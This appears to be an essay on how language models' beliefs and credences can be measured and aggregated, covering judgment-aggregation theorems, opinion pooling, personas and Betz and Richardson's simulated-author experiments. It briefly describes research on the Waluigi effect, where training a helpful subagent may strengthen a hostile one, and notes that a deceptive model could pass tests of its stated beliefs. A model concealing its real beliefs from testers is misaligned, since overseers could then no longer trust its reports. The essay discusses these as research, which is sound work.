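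Accuracy requires the state to be right where the model should have true beliefs. An answer distribution can meet this requirement, since a good model asked for the capital of France nearly always says Paris. But on settled questions the true answer is usually also the popular one, so a method can meet the requirement by detecting what most people say. Some early probes were over 80% accurate on common facts, but their accuracy fell to 40–60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

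To be coherent, the state must stay the same when the question is reworded and must follow the rules of logic and probability. The shares in one set of samples always sum to 1, so testing coherence requires related questions. If 60% of replies are "Geneva" but only 45% are "yes" when the model is asked whether the congress met in Switzerland, the frequencies are incoherent. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) tested models' confidence scores in this way, for example by checking whether a claim and its negation receive complementary scores, and found that the scores break basic rules of probability.

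*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes measuring a model's incoherence by how much money a bettor could be sure of winning from it. A model with credences of 0.75 in Geneva and 0.5 in Lyon would pay 1.25 for two tickets that each pay 1 if their city hosted the congress. At most one ticket can win, so the model loses at least 0.25 whatever happened in 1897. Andrews recommends testing coherence within a single role, because it isn't clear that a model's probabilities should agree across roles. A model could pass this test and still be wrong about nearly everything.

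Uniformity requires one way of reading the state to work across subjects. Researchers can count answers on any subject, but the same count may mean different things on different subjects. On the school word problems that Nakkiran and colleagues studied, an answer with a weak plurality was almost always right, but we shouldn't expect that for questions about obscure congresses.

Finally, the model must use the state to produce its output. If researchers changed a model's internal record of "umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false, and the model then recommended a newspaper for a walk in the rain, that would be evidence that it had been using the record. An answer distribution can't meet this criterion, because it is the output that the belief should help to produce. It can be evidence of a belief in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense, but not the belief itself. They accept that researchers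 may find no state that meets all four criteria, and they think talk of beliefs would then be much less helpful.

### Confidence inferred from choices

A behaviourist can attribute credences to a model from the bets it accepts, without appealing to an internal state. Suppose a model accepts a bet that gains it two points if the congress met in Geneva and loses it one point otherwise, but refuses the bet when the possible gain is only one point. If the model chooses bets to maximise its expected points, its credence that the congress met in Geneva is between a third and a half.

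The weak point is the assumption about the model's preferences. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested stated probabilities without that assumption. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, the decision should add no information about whether the patient has the condition beyond what the probability already gives. Choices should also shift from ruling the condition out towards diagnosing it as the stated probability rises.

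All sixteen combinations of model and medical task failed the first test, so the models' decisions drew on information that their stated probabilities left out. The gap was smaller for stronger models. Taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. On the second test, choices clearly shifted the right way in nine combinations and the wrong way in one, and the rest were unclear. Yamin and colleagues point out that passing both tests would not confirm the reported belief, and that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass.

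Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number could predict many kinds of output. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game and forecasting social science experiments. For every case they collected three judgments of probability and thirteen decisions, all at temperature 1. They then inferred a hidden credence z from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision j, their model was

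$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes}_j)}{1-\Pr(\text{yes}_j)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

Here α sets how readily the model answers yes, and β sets how sharply its choice responds to the credence. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of outputs correctly 80 to 95% of the time. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. Weaker models were less predictable, and their choices changed more when the same decision was framed as a bet or as a penalty for errors.

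These results favour stated confidence, the measure that Keeling and Street trusted least. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of a credence inferred from all the other outputs. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the probabilities stated by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 closely matched those implied by their decisions. Neither comparison included answer frequencies, so we don't know whether the fact that a model answers "Geneva" in 60% of samples would predict its bets as well as its stated confidence does.

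A mentalist can accept all this and still object that a number inferred from choices explains nothing about how the model works. But the mentalist standard may be too strict even for people. *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* (2013) expresses doubt that people generally have a stable credence before anyone asks. People readily give a number when asked, but it may have little to do with their earlier state of mind, and a different procedure would produce a different number.

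A model's credence can also form while it reasons. Smolin and Wilder sampled five opening passages of reasoning for each case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. In the two models they tested, the choice of passage explained about half the variation in the stated probabilities for a case. An answer frequency averages over such differences. Suppose a model reaches a credence of 0.9 in Geneva in six conversations out of ten and 0.15 in the other four, and draws a single answer from its credence in each. Then 60% of its replies will name Geneva, even though it is not 60% confident in any of the conversations.

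## Formal results on combining judgments and probabilities

A user who wants one answer from ten conflicting conversations has to combine their answers. A vote is enough for a single question, so six replies for Geneva beat three for Lyon. Voting is less safe when the questions are logically related, because the winning answers can contradict each other even if each reply is consistent with itself.

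### The discursive dilemma

Suppose a researcher gives a model three personas and asks each one whether the clockmakers met in Geneva (p), whether a watchmakers' guild paid for the congress (q), and whether both claims are true.

| | p: met in Geneva | q: guild paid | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum guide | true | true | true |
| Archivist | true | false | false |
| Trade historian | false | true | false |
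| Majority | true | true | false |

According to the majority, the congress met in Geneva, a guild paid for it, and these two claims are not both true. No persona gave this combination of answers, and the three can't all be true.

The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager found the pattern in courts. A defendant owes damages only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. A panel of three judges can accept each condition by two votes to one, yet reject liability by two to one. Lawyers worried that voting on the reasons and voting on the verdict gave different results. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018) recounts how the philosopher Philip Pettit shifted the emphasis to the contradiction among all the judgments the group accepts, and called the problem the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a starker case than the one in the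 table, in which three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that the loss is bearable, yet all three vote against buying it.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that the fault isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider any rule that turns individual judgments into group judgments, and ask it to meet three conditions:

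- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of rational individual judgments.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which view.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a claim depends only on the pattern of individual judgments about that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

They also require the group's judgments to be complete (the group accepts each claim or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). If the questions include p, q, "p and q" and the negation of "p and q", no rule for two or more people can meet all the conditions.

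The proof can be followed in the table, where the claims p, q and "not both" have two supporters each. By anonymity it doesn't matter which two, so by systematicity the rule must treat the three claims alike. If it accepts all three, its judgments are inconsistent. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", which implies the rejected claim p. For larger odd numbers of personas, List and Pettit add pairs in which one member accepts both p and q and the other rejects both, which keeps the three counts equal. For even numbers, they construct a tie between "p and q" and its negation, so the rule again has to accept both or neither.

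Systematicity is the condition to question. Mongin remarks that it has little in its favour except that many voting rules satisfy it. Later theorems replaced it with independence, which lets the rule differ from claim to claim but still settles each claim from judgments about that claim alone. Independence has a practical advantage, since whoever draws up the questions can't change the result on one by adding or dropping others. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* reports that if the questions are linked closely enough, and the rule must also respect unanimous verdicts, the only rules that satisfy independence are dictatorships, which always copy one fixed individual.

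Numerical answers can also become inconsistent when they are combined. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) imagine three experts who each estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the two. Each expert's figures are consistent. The median estimates of 106,000 euros and 26 million workers imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. Averages are inconsistent too, since the average inputs imply a GDP of 3,090 billion but the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion. The same can happen when someone samples a model many times for several linked quantities and averages each one separately. Dietrich and List prove a general impossibility theorem for such cases, and mention combining the inputs of several AI agents as one case where the problem arises.

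### Ways out of the dilemma

Every way around this result gives up one of its conditions, and the choice of condition can change the answer. Suppose that of ten replies, four accept both claims, three accept only the Geneva claim and three accept only the guild claim. Each claim then gets seven votes, but only four replies accept both, so a majority supports each claim separately but not the two together.

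| Rule | Met in Geneva | Guild paid | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority on each claim | yes | yes | no |
| Premise-based | yes | yes | yes |
| Conclusion-based | no verdict | no verdict | no |
| Distance-based | yes | yes | yes |
| More than two-thirds | yes | yes | no verdict |

A premise-based rule takes votes on the basic claims and deduces the rest. It gives up systematicity, and its result depends on which claims count as basic. Suppose the premises were instead "it met in Geneva" and "the two claims are either both true or both false". The first premise holds in seven replies but the second in only four, so the rule would yield the conclusion that the guild didn't pay, even though seven of the ten replies say it did. List and Pettit note that people often disagree about what should count as a premise.

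A conclusion-based rule takes a vote only on whether both claims are true. That is fine for a court that needs a verdict, but it gives no reason for it. A user who learned only that the two claims aren't both true would want to know which one was false.

Distance-based rules choose the consistent set of answers that needs the fewest total changes from the individual sets. In the ten-reply example, accepting everything differs from six of the replies on two answers each, for a total distance of 12. Accepting only Geneva or only the guild gives 14, and rejecting everything gives 18. The majority answers would give 10, but they are inconsistent, so these rules exclude them. Distance-based rules break independence because the verdict on each claim depends on answers to the others. They can also produce ties, which something else has to break. With the original three personas, each persona's set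 of answers has a total distance of 4, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates for three judges with the same pattern of votes.

Another option is to require more than a simple majority and leave some questions unanswered. For three claims, a threshold above two-thirds guarantees consistency. If more than two-thirds of the replies accept each of three statements, at least one reply must accept all three, and because that reply is consistent, the three statements are too. Here the rule accepts Geneva and the guild but neither accepts nor rejects "both". If it also accepted whatever follows from the claims it accepts, it would accept "both" with the support of four replies in ten.

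Majority voting also gives consistent judgments when a group's members can be lined up so that, for every claim, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other, a condition List and Pettit describe. If the number of members is odd, the majority then agrees with the middle member on every claim. A model's personas may not line up this way.

### Sampling personas as a linear pool

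The dilemma depends on forcing each claim to a yes or no. Suppose a model adopts persona z with probability P(z), then gives answer a with the probability that this persona would give it. Across many conversations, the answer's probability is

$$P(a) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(a \mid z)$$

This is a weighted average of the personas' probabilities, which statisticians call a linear pool. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, compare it to a random dictatorship, in which one member is chosen at random and decides alone. Each reply is therefore as consistent as the persona that wrote it.

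The frequencies are coherent too. If the three personas in the first table are equally likely, p has a probability of 2/3, q has 2/3 and "p and q" has 1/3. One person could hold all these credences at once by giving a probability of 1/3 each to "both", "only Geneva" and "only the guild". Averaging keeps probabilities coherent because the rules of probability involve sums, and an average of sums is the sum of the averages. Averaging failed in the GDP example because the constraint there was a product. The contradiction about the congress appears only when someone rounds each probability separately, turning 2/3 into yes and 1/3 into no.

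Probabilities thus avoid the most severe impossibility theorems, which allow only dictatorships when the judgments are yes-or-no. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reviews a theorem for cases with more than two possible states of the world. It shows that linear pools, which take a weighted average of the individual probabilities, are exactly the rules that preserve unanimous opinions and set each event's probability using only the individual probabilities for that event.

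But the weights must be the same for every question, which matters for language models. Suppose one persona is certain of Geneva and another of Lyon. If the question "Which city?" brings out the Geneva persona 60% of the time, but "Was it in Switzerland?" brings it out only 45% of the time, the model gives Geneva a higher probability than Switzerland, although both personas are coherent. Incoherent answer frequencies could therefore come from wording that changes which persona answers, rather than from incoherence in any persona's opinions.

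One can also object to settling each event separately. Dietrich and List doubt that the group's probability for "snow or wind" should depend only on people's views on that odd combination when their views on snow and on wind are available. Their companion paper, *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (2014), adapts the premise-based rule to probabilities by pooling the basic events first and letting the results constrain the rest. Under a variety of assumptions, this still leads to linear pooling.

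### Linear and logarithmic pools

The main rival is the logarithmic pool, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. It raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results and rescales them to sum to 1:

$$P_{\log}(a) = \frac{\prod_z P(a \mid z)^{w_z}}{\sum_{a'} \prod_z P(a' \mid z)^{w_z}}, \qquad \sum_z w_z = 1$$

Here are both pools for two personas with equal weights:

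| | Geneva | Lyon | Turin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum guide | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Trade historian | 0.300 | 0.510 | 0.190 |
| Linear pool | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.668 | 0.276 | 0.056 |

The logarithmic pool gives Turin less because the guide gives it a very low probability, and one low probability lowers a product more than it lowers an average. If the guide's figure for Turin fell to 0.0001, with the difference going to Lyon, Turin would still get 9.5% in the linear pool but only 0.6% in the logarithmic one. If the guide's figure were zero, the logarithmic pool would give Turin zero regardless of the other figures.

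The pools also respond differently to evidence. Suppose we find a newspaper cutting that is four times as likely to exist if the congress met in Lyon as if it met in either of the other cities. We could update each persona's probabilities on the cutting and then pool them, or pool first and then update the pooled probabilities.

| Probability of Lyon after the cutting | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
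|---|---|---|
| Revise, then pool | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Pool, then revise | 0.63 | 0.60 |

With a logarithmic pool, it makes no difference whether the personas update on the evidence before or after pooling, a property that Dietrich and List call external Bayesianity. The evidence multiplies every persona's probability for Lyon by the same factor, and because the weights sum to 1, it multiplies the pooled probability by that factor too. With a linear pool, someone who controlled when the group learned of the cutting could influence the result.

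The mismatch in the linear pool arises because the cutting should change the weights as well as each persona's answer. The historian gave Lyon a higher probability than the guide did, so the historian had more reason to expect the cutting. Anyone who was unsure which persona to trust should now trust the historian more. If the weights change from 50:50 to about 33:67, revising and then pooling also gives 0.63. Similarly, adding a document to a language model's prompt can change both what each persona would answer and which persona answers. A researcher who fixes the personas by prompt and always samples them equally removes the second effect, and should expect a result nearer 0.54.

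### When agreement should raise confidence

When the members agree on the probability of every outcome, both pools return those same probabilities. For example, if the only outcomes are Geneva and not-Geneva, and two sources both give Geneva a probability of 0.8, any linear or logarithmic average is also 0.8, which is sometimes too low.

Suppose Geneva and not-Geneva were equally likely initially, and each of two sources has its own evidence, independent of the other's once we know the truth. A source that moves from even odds to 0.8 has evidence that favours Geneva by four to one. Two such pieces of evidence favour it by sixteen to one, which gives a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94. Dietrich and List recommend multiplicative pooling for sources with private information like this. It multiplies the probabilities without first shrinking them by weights, and adjusts for what everyone already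 knew. If Geneva's probability was already 0.8 before either source looked at anything, and both are still at 0.8, neither has added any evidence and the pooled probability stays at 0.8.

The same example shows why averages tend to be underconfident. Each source is calibrated, since Geneva is right in 80% of the cases where the source gives it 0.8. When both sources give it 0.8, Geneva is right 94% of the time, but the average is still 0.8. The average can also be underconfident when one source is less informative than the other. If one always gives 0.5 and the other gives a calibrated 0.8, the average is 0.65 for something that happens 80% of the time. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, unless all the weight goes to one of them. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration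 Problem* (2014) adds that linear pools tend further toward underconfidence as the crowd becomes more diverse.

Forecasters often respond by extremising, or pushing the combined probability away from 0.5. A comment in the forum discussion *Aggregating forecasts* describes taking the geometric mean of the odds and strengthening it by a factor fitted to past data, with estimates between 1.161 and 3.921. If the factor multiplies the logarithm of the odds, a factor of 2 turns our two 0.8s into 0.94. The ends of the range would give 0.83 and 0.996, so the method's accuracy depends on the data used to fit the factor.

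The argument for extremising requires sources that have different information. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* gives the example of two analysts, one in Russia and one in the United States, who each follow the local news. Ten samples from a single model all draw on the same parameters, so the argument doesn't support extremising their answers. If all ten gave Geneva a probability of 0.8, treating them as independent would produce odds of about a million to one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that even panels of language models acting as judges make correlated errors.

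Reasoning paths are a partial exception. One path might draw on a Swiss yearbook and another on a French newspaper, and a reader who saw both could reasonably be more confident than either path alone would justify. But if the newspaper had copied the yearbook, the second path would add no evidence. The calibration result also assumes that the members are calibrated. When personas are overconfident, averaging can move their exaggerated probabilities closer to the truth, and extremising would then undo that improvement.

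### One unsure persona or many certain ones

A linear pool is easy to calculate, but the distributions that went into it are hard to recover. Suppose 70% of replies name Geneva and 30% name Lyon. One persona might write every reply and give Geneva a probability of 0.7, or 70% of conversations might bring out a persona that is certain of Geneva and the rest one that is certain of Lyon. A researcher can't tell which is true from replies to this one question, however many they collect.

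Entropy makes the difference precise. The entropy of an answer A, written H(A), measures how unpredictable it is:

$$H(A) = -\sum_a P(a)\log_2 P(a)$$

It is 0 bits if the answer is always the same and 1 bit if two answers are equally likely. If Z stands for the persona, the total splits into two parts:

$$H(A) = H(A \mid Z) + I(A;Z)$$

H(A|Z) is the average unpredictability of the answer once we know the persona. The mutual information I(A;Z) is how much knowing the persona reduces the answer's unpredictability.

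| What produces the 70/30 split | Total | Within a persona | Between personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| One persona, 70% for Geneva | 0.88 bits | 0.88 | 0 |
| 70% of personas certain of Geneva, 30% of Lyon | 0.88 bits | 0 | 0.88 |
| Half the personas 90% for Geneva, half 50% | 0.88 bits | 0.73 | 0.15 |

The third row shows one of infinitely many possible mixtures of the two explanations. The formula doesn't determine which one is correct, because it takes Z as given. Defining a "Geneva persona" as whoever says Geneva, for example, would put all the entropy between personas by definition. To avoid this circularity, researchers have to identify the persona by something other than the answer they want to explain.

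The easiest way is to set the persona themselves. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that, with standard persona prompts, each persona gave the same answer to a survey question on nearly every call. In that setting, nearly all the variation is between personas, as in the second row. Changing whitespace, punctuation or the opening of the prompt raised the entropy within a persona by only 0.003 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while a method that made larger changes to the prompt raised it by 0.417 nats.

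Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, gave GPT-4.1 sixteen personas, which varied in age and in traits such as patience and competitiveness, and had them play repeated games in which they could cooperate or defect. In the raw results, differences between personas made up 85–96% of the variation. But each persona played only six times under each condition, and one that cooperated all six times may still defect occasionally. When Nakajima allowed for this, the share fell to 63–71% under one standard assumption and to 47–53% under another. Persona prompts clearly mattered, but whether they accounted for most of the variation depended on an assumption that couldn't be tested with six games. Estimating the share requires many samples per persona as well as many personas.

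A model's unpredictability can be split into more than two parts. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) separates what the user's intended meaning explains, what the particular wording adds, and what remains when both are fixed. A study of beliefs could separate the effects of persona, wording and chance in the same way.

None of this shows which personas, if any, a model adopts when nobody prompts for one. Rigid answers under a persona prompt show how a model behaves when the prompt specifies its character, but an unprompted chatbot might still be a single unsure Assistant. To test for hidden personas, researchers need answers to related questions from the same conversation.

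### A network as a pool of subagents

Lee and colleagues propose that a network is a logarithmic pool. They model a subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as possible next tokens, and give each subagent a weight. A logarithmic pool suits a language model because the model's last step turns logits into probabilities, and adding logits has the same effect as multiplying probabilities. If several parts of the network each contribute to the logits, the output is a logarithmic pool of the distributions those parts would produce alone, up to the choice of weights.

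Their main question is when subagents benefit from combining. They assume that a subagent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome, and compare its expected welfare under the pool P with what it would get under its own distribution:

$$\Delta_i = \sum_o P(o)\log P_i(o) - \sum_o P_i(o)\log P_i(o)$$

A subagent gains if this quantity is positive. The results also assume a finite set of outcomes, each with a probability above zero, and consider one step of the text at a time.

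With only two outcomes, two subagents that disagree can't both gain from pooling. The pooled probability of "yes" must lie between theirs. The subagent with the lower probability gains from a rise only if its own probability is above 1/2, and the one with the higher probability gains from a fall only if its own is below 1/2. These conditions can't both hold, because the lower probability would then exceed the higher one.

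With three outcomes, pooling can benefit every subagent. Suppose two subagents each give Geneva 0.80, but one gives Lyon 0.19 and Turin 0.01 while the other reverses those two figures. An equal logarithmic pool gives Geneva 0.90 and the other cities 0.05 each. Each subagent's expected welfare rises from −0.54 to −0.51, because the pool puts more probability on the answer they both favor. A linear pool keeps Geneva at 0.80 and gives the other cities 0.10 each, which lowers each subagent's expected welfare to −0.81. Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool can never make some members better off without making others worse off.

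In this theory, a subagent's "welfare" rises when the pool favours what the subagent already expected, whether or not that is true, so the rise to 0.90 is no evidence that the congress met in Geneva. The theory treats an agent's predictions as its preferences. This may suit a network trained to predict text, but it fits ordinary belief badly, because someone who expects rain may not want it.

Other theorems on the stability of these coalitions show that some sets of subagents can't all benefit, whatever their weights, and that a subagent can gain from a coalition while one of its own parts loses. If a distribution can be split into subagents that all strictly gain, so can every distribution close enough to it.

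The most important theorem for questions about belief is that any distribution with no zero probabilities can be written as a logarithmic pool of any number of distinct subagents greater than one. For example, a 70% probability of Geneva could be an equally weighted pool of two subagents that assign it 90% and 38%, or of countless other pairs. The existence of a decomposition is therefore no evidence that the network contains those subagents. Lee and colleagues say that their subagents need not be recognisable personas or circuits, and they offer the mathematics as a baseline.

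They apply it to the Waluigi effect, the observation that training a model to behave well can make the opposite behaviour easier to bring out. They call the helpful subagent Luigi and its hostile counterpart Waluigi. If training raises Luigi's weight, hardly changes the model's overall distribution, and takes no weight from any subagent on Luigi's side, then some opposed subagent must gain weight. Another theorem holds that, for a small fixed amount of change, bringing Waluigi out and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. The first result follows largely from the requirement that the overall distribution stay nearly the same, and only experiments can show whether real training meets it. Both theorems rely on approximations for small changes.

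Linear and logarithmic pools make different predictions when the members are known. Suppose one author gives Geneva a probability of 0.8, Lyon 0.001 and Turin 0.199, and another swaps the figures for Geneva and Lyon. A model that picks an author at random will name Turin about 20% of the time. A model that pools the two authors' probabilities logarithmically will name it 78% of the time, because the first author nearly rules out Lyon and the second nearly rules out Geneva. Researchers can look for compromise answers like Turin if they know what each author would have written, as they do when they train a model on simulated authors.

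## Experiments with models trained on simulated authors

Nobody knows what all the authors behind a chatbot's training data believed, so it is hard to check whether training on text produces a linear pool of their opinions. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, avoided this problem by simulating small societies of authors with consistent opinions. They trained a model on each society's texts and compared the model's degrees of belief with those authors' opinions.

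### Authors who rank tennis players

The simulated authors write in the artificial language of Betz and Richardson's 2023 study. We can read its 200 objects as tennis players and its sentences as "a is taller than b" or "a is shorter than b". No two players are the same height, and if a is taller than b and b is taller than c, then a is taller than c.

Each author ranks some of the players and has no view on the rest, so each author's beliefs are consistent. Authors write only what they believe, and their texts often contain short arguments, such as two comparisons followed by a third that they imply. In half of the societies, authors can write about any two players they have ranked. In the other half, they compare only players fewer than 50 places apart and leave readers to infer the other comparisons.

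Each society has 5, 15 or 25 authors, who share a ranking of none, a quarter, half or three quarters of the players. Betz and Richardson created five societies for each combination of settings, 120 in all. Each society produced 101,000 texts, split equally among its authors. They trained a separate model from scratch on each set of texts, using T5, a network design that can fill gaps in a text as well as continue it. As in the 2023 study, a model's belief was the probability it gave to the hidden symbol, here "taller".

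The researchers compared this probability with the vote ratio, which is the average over authors when each counts as 1 for asserting the sentence, 0 for asserting its negation and 0.5 for being unable to write either. If three of five authors say that a is taller, one says that b is taller and one can write neither, the vote ratio for "a is taller" is 3.5/5, or 0.7.

### How closely beliefs followed the votes

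The published results are mean squared differences between belief and vote ratio. Their square roots give the typical size of the gap:

| Society | No author can write on the sentence | Up to a third | One to two thirds | More than two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 authors, any comparison | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 25 authors, any comparison | – | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 5 authors, near comparisons only | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
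| 25 authors, near comparisons only | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Where most authors had a view they could write down, the models came close to the vote ratio. This supports the idea that training on text produces something like a linear pool. The match was best when authors wrote only near comparisons, probably because each comparison then appeared about twice as often in the texts.

The large gaps on the left are harder to interpret, because the vote ratio counts silence as 0.5. Every author might believe that a player near the top of the ranking is taller than one near the bottom, yet never write it because the two are too far apart. A model that correctly infers this from the texts will have a belief far from 0.5, which the comparison counts as a deviation. But the gaps are also large in societies where authors could write any comparison, so some models had firm beliefs about pairs that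 no author had ranked. Overall, the models' beliefs were also closer to 0 or 1 than the vote ratios were, except in models trained on many authors who strongly disagreed.

### Inconsistent beliefs or coherent averages

The sentences "a is taller than b", "b is taller than c" and "c is taller than a" can't all be true. Betz and Richardson checked the models' beliefs in such triples with a rule from fuzzy logic, which treats truth as a matter of degree. If x₁ and x₂ are the two lowest of the three degrees of belief, the rule requires

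$$x_1 + x_2 - 1 \le 0$$

Some models broke this rule in as many as one in five triples. Models tended to break it more often when their authors' vote ratios also broke it more often, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson conclude that the models run into discursive dilemmas.

With a correlation of 0.54, the vote ratios statistically account for about 29% of the variation between models. Disagreement between authors could explain part of this correlation, since authors who disagree more will produce more violations in the vote ratios and may also write texts that are harder to learn from.

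A bigger problem with calling the violations inconsistencies is that coherent degrees of belief can break the rule. Suppose three authors rank the players, tallest first, as a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Two of the three say that a is taller than b, two that b is taller than c, and two that c is taller than a. Each vote ratio is 2/3, and 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 is 1/3, so the rule is broken. Someone who gave each ranking a probability of 1/3 would have these same degrees of belief, and they are coherent. Every ranking makes at least one and at most two of the three sentences true, so the degrees of belief need only sum to between 1 and 2, and these sum to 2.

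| Belief in a > b, b > c, c > a | Fuzzy rule | As probabilities | Rounded to yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | broken | coherent (sum 2) | contradictory |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 | broken | coherent (sum 1.9) | consistent |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | broken | incoherent (sum 2.5) | tie on the third |

Betz and Richardson give degrees of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 as an example of a violation, but these also sum to 2 and are coherent. Under the rule, even some beliefs that would give a consistent set of answers after rounding count as violations, as the second row shows.

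When every author takes a side on all three sentences, the vote ratios are averages of consistent opinions and therefore coherent, as would be a model that copied them exactly. The 0.5 for silence can introduce real incoherence into the vote ratios, as in the third row. Suppose there is only one author, who ranks a 30 places above b and b 30 places above c, but never compares players 50 or more places apart. The vote ratios are then 1 for "a is taller than b", 1 for "b is taller than c" and 0.5 for "c is taller than a". These ratios are incoherent, but this can't be a discursive dilemma because that requires more than one author.

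The one-in-five figure therefore counts both harmless averages and incoherent triples. Every triple that sums to more than 2 also breaks the fuzzy rule, so even in the worst models, at most about a fifth of the triples can be incoherent in this way. The experiment is better evidence that models average their authors' opinions than that averaging makes their degrees of belief inconsistent.

In their 2023 follow-up, Betz and Richardson tested the rules of probability directly on models trained on 60 new sets of texts, each by 15 authors. The models' beliefs in a sentence and its negation summed to 1, as they should. But the beliefs changed when the experimenters swapped the order of sentences in the prompt, and they broke the multiplication rule, which requires

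$$P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$$

These models were therefore also incoherent by the standard of probability. The failures are in how a belief changes with the text before it, which a vote ratio for a single sentence doesn't describe.

The follow-up also replaced the fuzzy rule with a new one, that belief in a conclusion must be at least the product of the beliefs in its two premises. Betz and Richardson say this isn't a rule of probability either. The three authors' averages are coherent but break it, since the belief that a is taller than c is 1/3, which is less than 4/9, the product of the beliefs in the premises.

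### Reflective equilibrium as self-training

The philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls described a method of justifying beliefs called reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgments until they fit each other. Betz and Richardson imitated this method by training their models on the models' own writing. At each of 600 steps, a model received 200 prompts built from sentences it strongly believed and wrote five texts for each. The software kept sentences from the highest-scoring texts, hid their symbols and trained the model to fill them in.

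Suppose a model strongly believes that a is taller than b and that b is taller than c, but also leans towards believing that c is taller than a. It has learned from its authors how arguments proceed, so after writing the first two sentences it may write that a is taller than c. Training on that sentence then weakens its belief that c is taller than a. The models did sometimes write sentences they had little belief in, as this explanation requires.

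In models trained on 15 strongly disagreeing authors who wrote only near comparisons, violations of the fuzzy rule fell from about 15% of triples to under 4%. A baseline that ran the same loop on the authors' original texts showed no comparable improvement, so more practice at filling gaps doesn't explain the gain.

A model could also satisfy the fuzzy rule by moving every belief to 0.5, and the overconfident models did become much less confident at first. But their beliefs then grew more definite again while violations kept falling, so a shift toward 0.5 can't fully explain the drop in violations. The follow-up found that self-training also reduced violations of the multiplication rule and the effect of sentence order, which is better evidence that the models became more coherent.

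### Gains in coherence and gains in truth

None of this makes the models more accurate, because the simulated players have no true heights. In the follow-up, Betz and Richardson gave each self-trained model a new statement that contradicted something all 15 authors had agreed on. When they included the statement in the self-training loop, the models came to believe it fully and adjusted related beliefs roughly as it required, with no significant loss of probabilistic coherence. This is sensible if the new statement is true, but the procedure would work equally well with a false one.

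Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of when coherence should improve accuracy. They define the coherence of a set of answers by how probable a pretrained model finds them together:

$$\chi(a_1,\dots,a_n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log_2 P(a_k \mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1})$$

In one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, 30% of the probability is on people who put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. Mustard is slightly more popular than mayonnaise for one dish and ketchup for the other, at 35% each, but the two occur together only 17.5% of the time. Choosing the most popular answer to each question separately can therefore produce mustard and ketchup, although the most coherent pair is mayonnaise on both. To search for coherent answers to many questions, the method repeatedly picks one question and draws a new answer given the current answers to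 the others. Qiu and colleagues connect this process to reflective equilibrium.

On this theory, any gain in accuracy comes from what the model learned in pretraining. Qiu and colleagues' main theorem concerns methods that choose a set of answers by weighing how well it fits known examples against how improbable the whole set is. The theorem gives a lower limit on accuracy in the worst cases, which is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that generated the data. They stress that a better guaranteed minimum doesn't make a method the best in practice, and they didn't compare the method with alternatives.

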